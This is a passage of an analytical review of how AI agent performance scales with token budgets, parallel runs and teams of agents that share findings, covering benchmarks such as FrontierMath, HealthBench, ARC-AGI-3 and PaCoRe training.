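A further problem with HealthBench is that another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. They argue that these errors cancel out because they are too high about as often as too low. Errors cancel in an average, but the parallel score counts a success if any of ten runs reaches the pass mark. Suppose an answer deserves 0.2, the pass mark is 0.38, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. One such answer would pass 23%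 of the time, but at least one of ten would pass 92% of the time. The actual errors cluster on certain questions, which weakens this effect, but noisy grading probably still accounts for some of the 28-point gain.

The same check supports the HLE result. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, too few to explain the 19-point gain. But it also rejected 12% of the right answers, so a second attempt sometimes succeeded only because the grader accepted a different wording.

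Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, so the other nine runs add fewer, and they also seem to make better use of a long run.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a later study, finds a limit to that advantage. It measures coding agents in Elo, a rating scale that originated in chess, as they work on optimisation problems from AtCoder programming contests. The paper proves that the best of k independent attempts gains Elo in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. After the first few context compactions, the agents improved no faster than that, while expert human contestants improved faster. If this holds more widely, a very long run eventually becomes about as effective as a series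 of separate attempts. That would fit the results on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where the two ways of using the budget differ by less than 3 points at the cap.

### Checking work and changing course

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the agent use them productively, such as by running code, testing a result or revising an approach. AISI likewise reports the largest gains where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes. This explanation fits the benchmarks with the largest and smallest gains well. An agent on a terminal or cybersecurity task can see when a command fails, while a model writing a medical reply gets no such feedback.

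The ability to check explains the benchmarks in the middle less well. SWE-Bench Pro agents can run code too, yet their curves were nearly flat after 16 million tokens. HLE offers no tools, but its scores kept rising. About six benchmarks are also too few to separate the effect of checking from that of their other differences, including task length, usual budget and grading quality.

Checking also helps little if the agent never changes its approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job is to improve another model's benchmark scores by training it. The model's score rose one point for every 3.7 million extra tokens the agents used on GSM8K and every 0.9 million on HumanEval, with most of the gains coming early. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could be chance. The agents had used the tokens to refine the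 strategy they started with. An AIME score is easy to check, so the obstacle here was the choice of strategy.

### Token needs and human working time

Longer tasks need more tokens, which could explain why so many curves rise smoothly. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. The relationship is roughly a power law:

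tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the token requirement by 1.6 to 2. A fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a failure on one of them may only mean the run was too short. For example, an expert would need an estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

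Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and cybersecurity tasks. The summary's round numbers also don't match the formula. The summary gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, but the formula's exponent is at most 1, so a task sixty times as long should need at most sixty times as many tokens.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain how such differences between tasks produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If attempts at a hard problem are independent, a 90% chance of success takes about 22 times as many attempts as a 10% chance, whatever the success rate p of a single attempt. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies much less than independent attempts would imply. The curve for one task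 is therefore closer to a step, where the agent almost always fails below a certain budget and soon reaches its highest success rate above it. They model this as a random walk in which the agent's progress drifts towards a solution with some noise.

If the steps for different tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes the same additional share of tasks solvable, and the benchmark's average rises in a straight line on that scale. Exponential curves for single problems average into a power law under repeated sampling in a similar way, but here the spread in task length matters as well as the spread in p.

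Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against conflating two reasons that inference costs can rise. Models may complete larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute, relative to the cost of human labour, on the same task. A curve that rises because models become able to complete longer tasks mostly shows the first effect. The gains from repeated answers on HLE look more like the second.

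### How the budget changes comparisons between models

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into three parts: reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks, and reliability is how often its runs on those tasks succeed. The table converts their regression results into the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

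| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Output tokens per solution | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the CTFs it improved most on the harder tasks. But reach and reliability both depend on p, the chance of solving a task in a single run. In ten runs, a task with p = 0.1 is solved at least twice only 26% of the time, while one with p = 0.5 is solved at least twice 99% of the time. So a newly reached task may be one the older model could already solve occasionally.

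Newer models gain more at large token budgets on some benchmarks, so the budget can determine which model scores higher. In the June study, growth per tenfold increase in tokens rose clearly with release date on the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but barely on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with a million tokens and gains 2 points from a tenfold increase, while model B solves 36% and gains 10. Model A would lead by 4 points on a leaderboard with a one-million limit but trail by 4 on one with a ten-million limit.

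The budget also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier. The gap between the two grew from about 1.3 hours to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from about 3 to 3.5.

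Across models released over the previous year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. A trend 60% steeper than that would double it about every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

Tokens are not the only limit on the horizon. If they were, then by the power law above, a budget 20 times larger would have extended the horizon at least 20-fold, but it grew only six- or sevenfold. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to go wrong. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

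METR (2026) argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory when returns haven't levelled off, and suggests also reporting the rate of return. This is the number of points gained per doubling of spending for a log-linear curve, and the elasticity for a power law, meaning the percentage increase in the score for each 1% increase in spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the score takes four times the money.

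*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly agrees with AISI's findings. It reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period, but that this number grew over time. The gain per token showed no consistent trend, whereas AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra compute. The June results suggest that both findings can be right, depending on the benchmark.

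### Scaling within and beyond training compute

The growth in useful budgets may reflect a change in what models learn during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, more compute improves performance only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would do no better with a million. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving well beyond that amount.

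A single enormous training task would distort the largest amount, so Tillman uses a threshold N instead. Tasks that each use at most N account for 99% of the total training compute. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope compares growth beyond N with the earlier trend. If f is the curve fitted below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the value p that satisfies

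performance at C = f(N) + p · ( f(C) − f(N) )

This p is unrelated to the single-attempt success rate. If the earlier trend predicts a gain of 20 points between N and 100N, and the model gains 10, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means that compute beyond N produces no further gain.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. This timing roughly fits the March study, in which AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, while many earlier models levelled off quickly. The FrontierMath results also fit, since the curves of the two oldest models flattened first.

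These results can't confirm the explanation, because outsiders don't know N. A company that trained its models on longer tasks would raise N, and the new models would use larger budgets without extrapolating. The token counts in AISI's charts also include text that the models reread, so they aren't directly comparable to the length of a chain of thought in training.

Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics, and lower ones where progress is hard to judge. The HealthBench results probably don't support this. Their curves went flat at 16,000 tokens, which is the amount of reasoning AISI allowed in a single model call and less than many models use in training, so the task or its grading is a more likely cause than the models failing to extrapolate beyond their training lengths.

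## Attempts that share their findings

When AISI split a token budget among ten runs, each run started from scratch. If one agent found a useful trick early and then got stuck, the other nine had to find it themselves. Best-of-N has the same weakness, since it compares attempts only after they have finished.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, describe this waste with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m discoveries in a fixed order, and agent i takes time X_ij to make discovery j. The time k agents need is then

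independent agents: min over i of ( Σ_j X_ij )

agents that share: Σ_j ( min over i of X_ij )

Agents that share their findings never take longer as a group than agents that work independently, because the group can move on as soon as any member makes the next discovery. Without sharing, the group has to wait until a single agent has made every discovery itself.

Sharing findings can make a very large difference. Suppose a task needs ten discoveries, each of which takes an agent an hour on average (with a constant chance of success per minute), and five agents have four hours. The chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is 4%, while a team that shares finishes 99.5% of the time. Matching the team would take about 650 independent agents. If the task needs only one discovery, sharing makes no difference. Sharing also helps less if the agents start to copy one another. If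 the five make each discovery only as fast as two agents searching independently, the team finishes 28% of the time.

The model assumes that everyone can immediately tell whether a discovery is real and adopt it without extra work. Park and colleagues present the model as an illustration and test the idea separately with real agents.

### Teams on ARC-AGI-3

Their main test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal by playing. Each game has 6 to 10 levels, with a limit on the number of actions per level. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on these games, so the researchers used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had plenty of room to improve.

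The agents in a team were identical, with no assigned roles and no leader. They worked in a shared directory that held a log of messages, a record of scores and evidence against approaches that had failed. Each agent had to declare an approach that no other agent had claimed. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep some variation of its own.

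The researchers ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size on each of the 25 public games. A game counts as solved if any agent clears every level.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team that shares findings | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Same number of independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The paper's main claim is that a team of agents matches about four times as many independent agents, and that this multiplier grows with team size, from 4.3 for three agents to 6.6 for five. But the solve rates are very low, and even the teams of five failed on 92% of their runs.

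All the successes of the five-agent teams came from four games. The 33-agent column below shows the usual pass@k estimate, calculated from the 64 single-agent runs.

| Game | 1 agent | 5 independent | 33 independent | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 9.4% | 39.9% | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 52% | 15% |
| The other 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

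On average, the 33 independent agents match the team, but they do better on AR25 and SB26 and worse on LP85. The figure of 33 is also sensitive to chance, because single agents solved AR25 and SB26 in only one of 64 runs each. One more success on either game would have lowered the figure to about 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64.

The evidence from LP85 is much stronger. Zero successes in 64 runs is consistent with a single-attempt success rate of up to about 4.6%, but at that rate five independent agents would solve the game only 21% of the time. The team solved it 65% of the time, which is hard to explain by luck.

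Measures of partial progress depend less on a few games. Teams of five got further than five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games, and fell behind by at most 0.85 levels on the other 7. The benchmark's official score, which also rewards using few actions, averaged 3.8% for a single agent and 8.9% for a member of a five-agent team, so sharing seems to have helped the typical agent as well as the best one. But measuring partial progress also gives a smaller multiplier. Teams of five came within four levels of the end in 33.6% of runs, barely more than the 32.9% for five independent agents.

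### The cost of sharing

By the end, a team of three had written about 8 million output tokens and a team of five about 24 million, each nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better because the teams spent part of their effort coordinating.

Teams were more efficient at larger budgets. Park and colleagues report that independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens to match a team of three, and 4.9 times as many to match a team of five. These ratios are higher than the other figures imply. If each independent agent uses a little over half as many tokens as a team member, 13 of them should use a little over twice as many as a team of three, and 33 should use over three times as many as a team of five. Either way, the team uses fewer tokens, but the count includes only the text that agents write,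 and team members also have to read one another's messages.

The researchers also gave a single agent the whole team's action budget, five times the usual number of actions, on two games where sharing had helped. The single agent never finished SB26 and did far worse than the team on LP85. When they instead divided one agent's normal budget among five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games. In AISI's tests, splitting a budget too finely also hurt ordinary parallel runs.

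### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In two longer tasks, agents could check their numerical score as often as they liked. In the first, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces made of square cells (polyominoes) into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. The best published score was 0.894.

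| Model and time limit | Separate agents | Best score | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 60 | 0.883 | 20 teams of 3 | 0.945 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.891 | 2 teams of 4 | 0.910 |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.893 | 2 teams of 4 | 0.922 |

The three-hour comparison is fair, since both sides used 60 agents. In the 72-hour comparisons, the separate agents outnumbered the team members and still lost. However, these comparisons use the best run in each group, so they are weak evidence of how a typical team performs. Only two Sonnet teams had 72 hours, which is probably why they did worse than the best three-hour team.

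The record of the 0.945 run shows how sharing helped. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third then counted contact with the walls of the box as well. Other teams also considered trying every orientation but struggled to keep the search within the two-second limit per case. The best single agent also tried maximising contact but didn't reach the same quality in three hours.

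The second task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, with at least 99.4% accuracy. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, which Park and colleagues reached by compressing an existing open-source model. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked as a team for 96 hours. The team trailed for the first hour or so, passed the human solution after about 20 hours, and finished at 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes.

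The agents never saw the test images, but they learned each submission's test accuracy. The final program scored 99.41%, one image in 10,000 above the threshold, so some of the last savings may be specific to this test set. This matters more for the comparison with the human solution than for the comparison with independent agents, because the independent agents had the same feedback.

### Tasks where progress is hard to measure

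Sharing brought no clear advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. One Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks. At least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%, and a team of two that shared findings solved 60.7%. Park and colleagues think this is because the official checker runs only after the agent has finished. Some tasks include tests that an agent can run while working, but these may cover only part of the job. In a task to set up a mailing list, the available test checks that people can subscribe but not that they can unsubscribe or receive announcements. When agents can't confirm intermediate progress, the task is effectively one that needs a single discovery.

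The comparison also puts the team at a disadvantage, because its two members produced one shared result. The 60.7% is therefore selection accuracy, while the 62.4% is coverage. Someone who has no checker and needs one result would do better with the team than with a single agent. The 1.7-point gap also means little because it comes from only two runs of the team and four of the single agent.

Lack of feedback may also explain why earlier experiments with groups of models were often disappointing. In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers and try to agree. According to Park and colleagues, this often does no better than a single model reasoning step by step, and agents may defer to a wrong majority or dilute the most knowledgeable member's view. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues held the prompts, tools and compute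 constant and changed only how agents coordinate. As the title suggests, a benefit measured with an older model may also shrink with a newer one.

### PaCoRe: training a model to combine attempts

Park and colleagues used only instructions to get their agents to share findings. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would increasingly train agents to coordinate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used similar training on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

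PaCoRe works in rounds:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the problem.
2. The system keeps only the conclusion of each attempt and discards the reasoning.
3. The model receives the problem again, together with all the conclusions, and makes new attempts.
4. In the last round, it makes one attempt, and the system returns that answer.

Discarding the reasoning keeps the input short, so the total can reach millions of tokens even though the model can read far fewer at once. When Hu and colleagues passed on the full reasoning instead, accuracy fell as compute grew.

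They trained the model with RLVR on maths and coding problems. At first they kept only maths problems on which at least one but fewer than 9 of 24 earlier attempts were right. The limit for coding problems was 15. Copying the most common answer would usually fail on such problems, so the model had to learn to judge the conclusions.

The low setting uses 4 attempts before the final one, the medium setting uses 16, and the high setting uses 32 followed by a second round of 4. HMMT is a mathematics competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

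| Setting | HMMT 2025 | Tokens per problem | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 75.4% | 48,000 | 70.6% | 34,000 |
| PaCoRe, low | 88.1% | 243,000 | 75.8% | 188,000 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 92.9% | 869,000 | 76.7% | 659,000 |
| PaCoRe, high | 94.5% | 1,796,000 | 78.2% | 1,391,000 |

On HMMT, accuracy rose by 2.6 points per doubling of tokens from the low to the medium setting, and by 1.5 from medium to high. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were smaller but increased from 0.5 to 1.4 points per doubling. The highest HMMT score slightly exceeds GPT-5's 93.2%, although GPT-5 used only about 16,000 tokens per problem.

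Voting among the starting model's attempts scored lower than PaCoRe on HMMT. It reached 85.9% with 16 samples but fell to 84.7% with 256, which took more than 12 million tokens. Part of PaCoRe's lead may come from its extra training, because Hu and colleagues do not report a vote among the trained model's own attempts.

Training mattered most on LiveCodeBench, where the starting model gained little from more compute when it went through the same rounds. Hu and colleagues found that it tended to ignore the earlier conclusions and start the problem over. On maths problems, a model without this training can at least pick the most common answer, but that shortcut doesn't work for code.

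They also report that, as training went on, the model more often answered correctly when every conclusion it had received was wrong. They take this as evidence that it learned to build on flawed work. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that ignored the conclusions would also sometimes be right, and more often as its own p increased.

PaCoRe answers without a checker, and its scores are selection accuracy, so sharing can help without outside feedback, at least if the model has been trained to judge what it reads. The shared attempts still need to contain something useful. On Apex, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the starting model solved none, and PaCoRe reached only 2.3% with about 2.7 million tokens per problem.

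### Do much larger groups help?

All these results come from small groups of agents. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mostly increases speed. He thinks the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he accepts that the data are limited. He therefore considers even millions of copies of today's models unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs.

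The packing results are the best evidence against the first part of this argument. If teams were only faster, separate agents should have caught up when they had more time. But with 72 hours each, the best of 12 Sonnet agents reached 0.891, well below what one team of three reached in three hours. LP85 also went from never solved to usually solved.

Other evidence supports Naam. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish in larger teams. They also cite an Anthropic report in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but used about as many tokens per vulnerability when both groups searched the same code. A growing advantage over independent agents does not rule out diminishing returns. The solve rate on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 2.1 points per added agent between one and three agents, and by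 1.7 between three and five.

Toby Ord has tried to measure the loss from running agents side by side. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises his analysis, in which a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many, and the group could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth giving one agent three to five times as many tokens:

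equivalent increase in one agent's tokens = (increase in agents)^λ, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7

By this formula, 10,000 agents would match one agent given 80 to 625 times as many tokens. The gain is far less than proportional to the number of agents, but it keeps growing as agents are added. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because he thinks a high one makes runaway AI progress more likely. Clark adds that better coordination could raise the returns.

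Ord's result and the ARC-AGI-3 result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, a team beat a single agent that had five times the actions. How well a single agent does depends on how well it uses a long run, and Sonnet 4.6 used the extra actions badly on the two games tested. A newer model that keeps improving over a long run would be harder for a team to beat.

The largest group so far, about 10,000 agents, found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). This is one success at one group size, so we can't tell from it how results scale with the number of agents, or whether 1,000 would have been enough.
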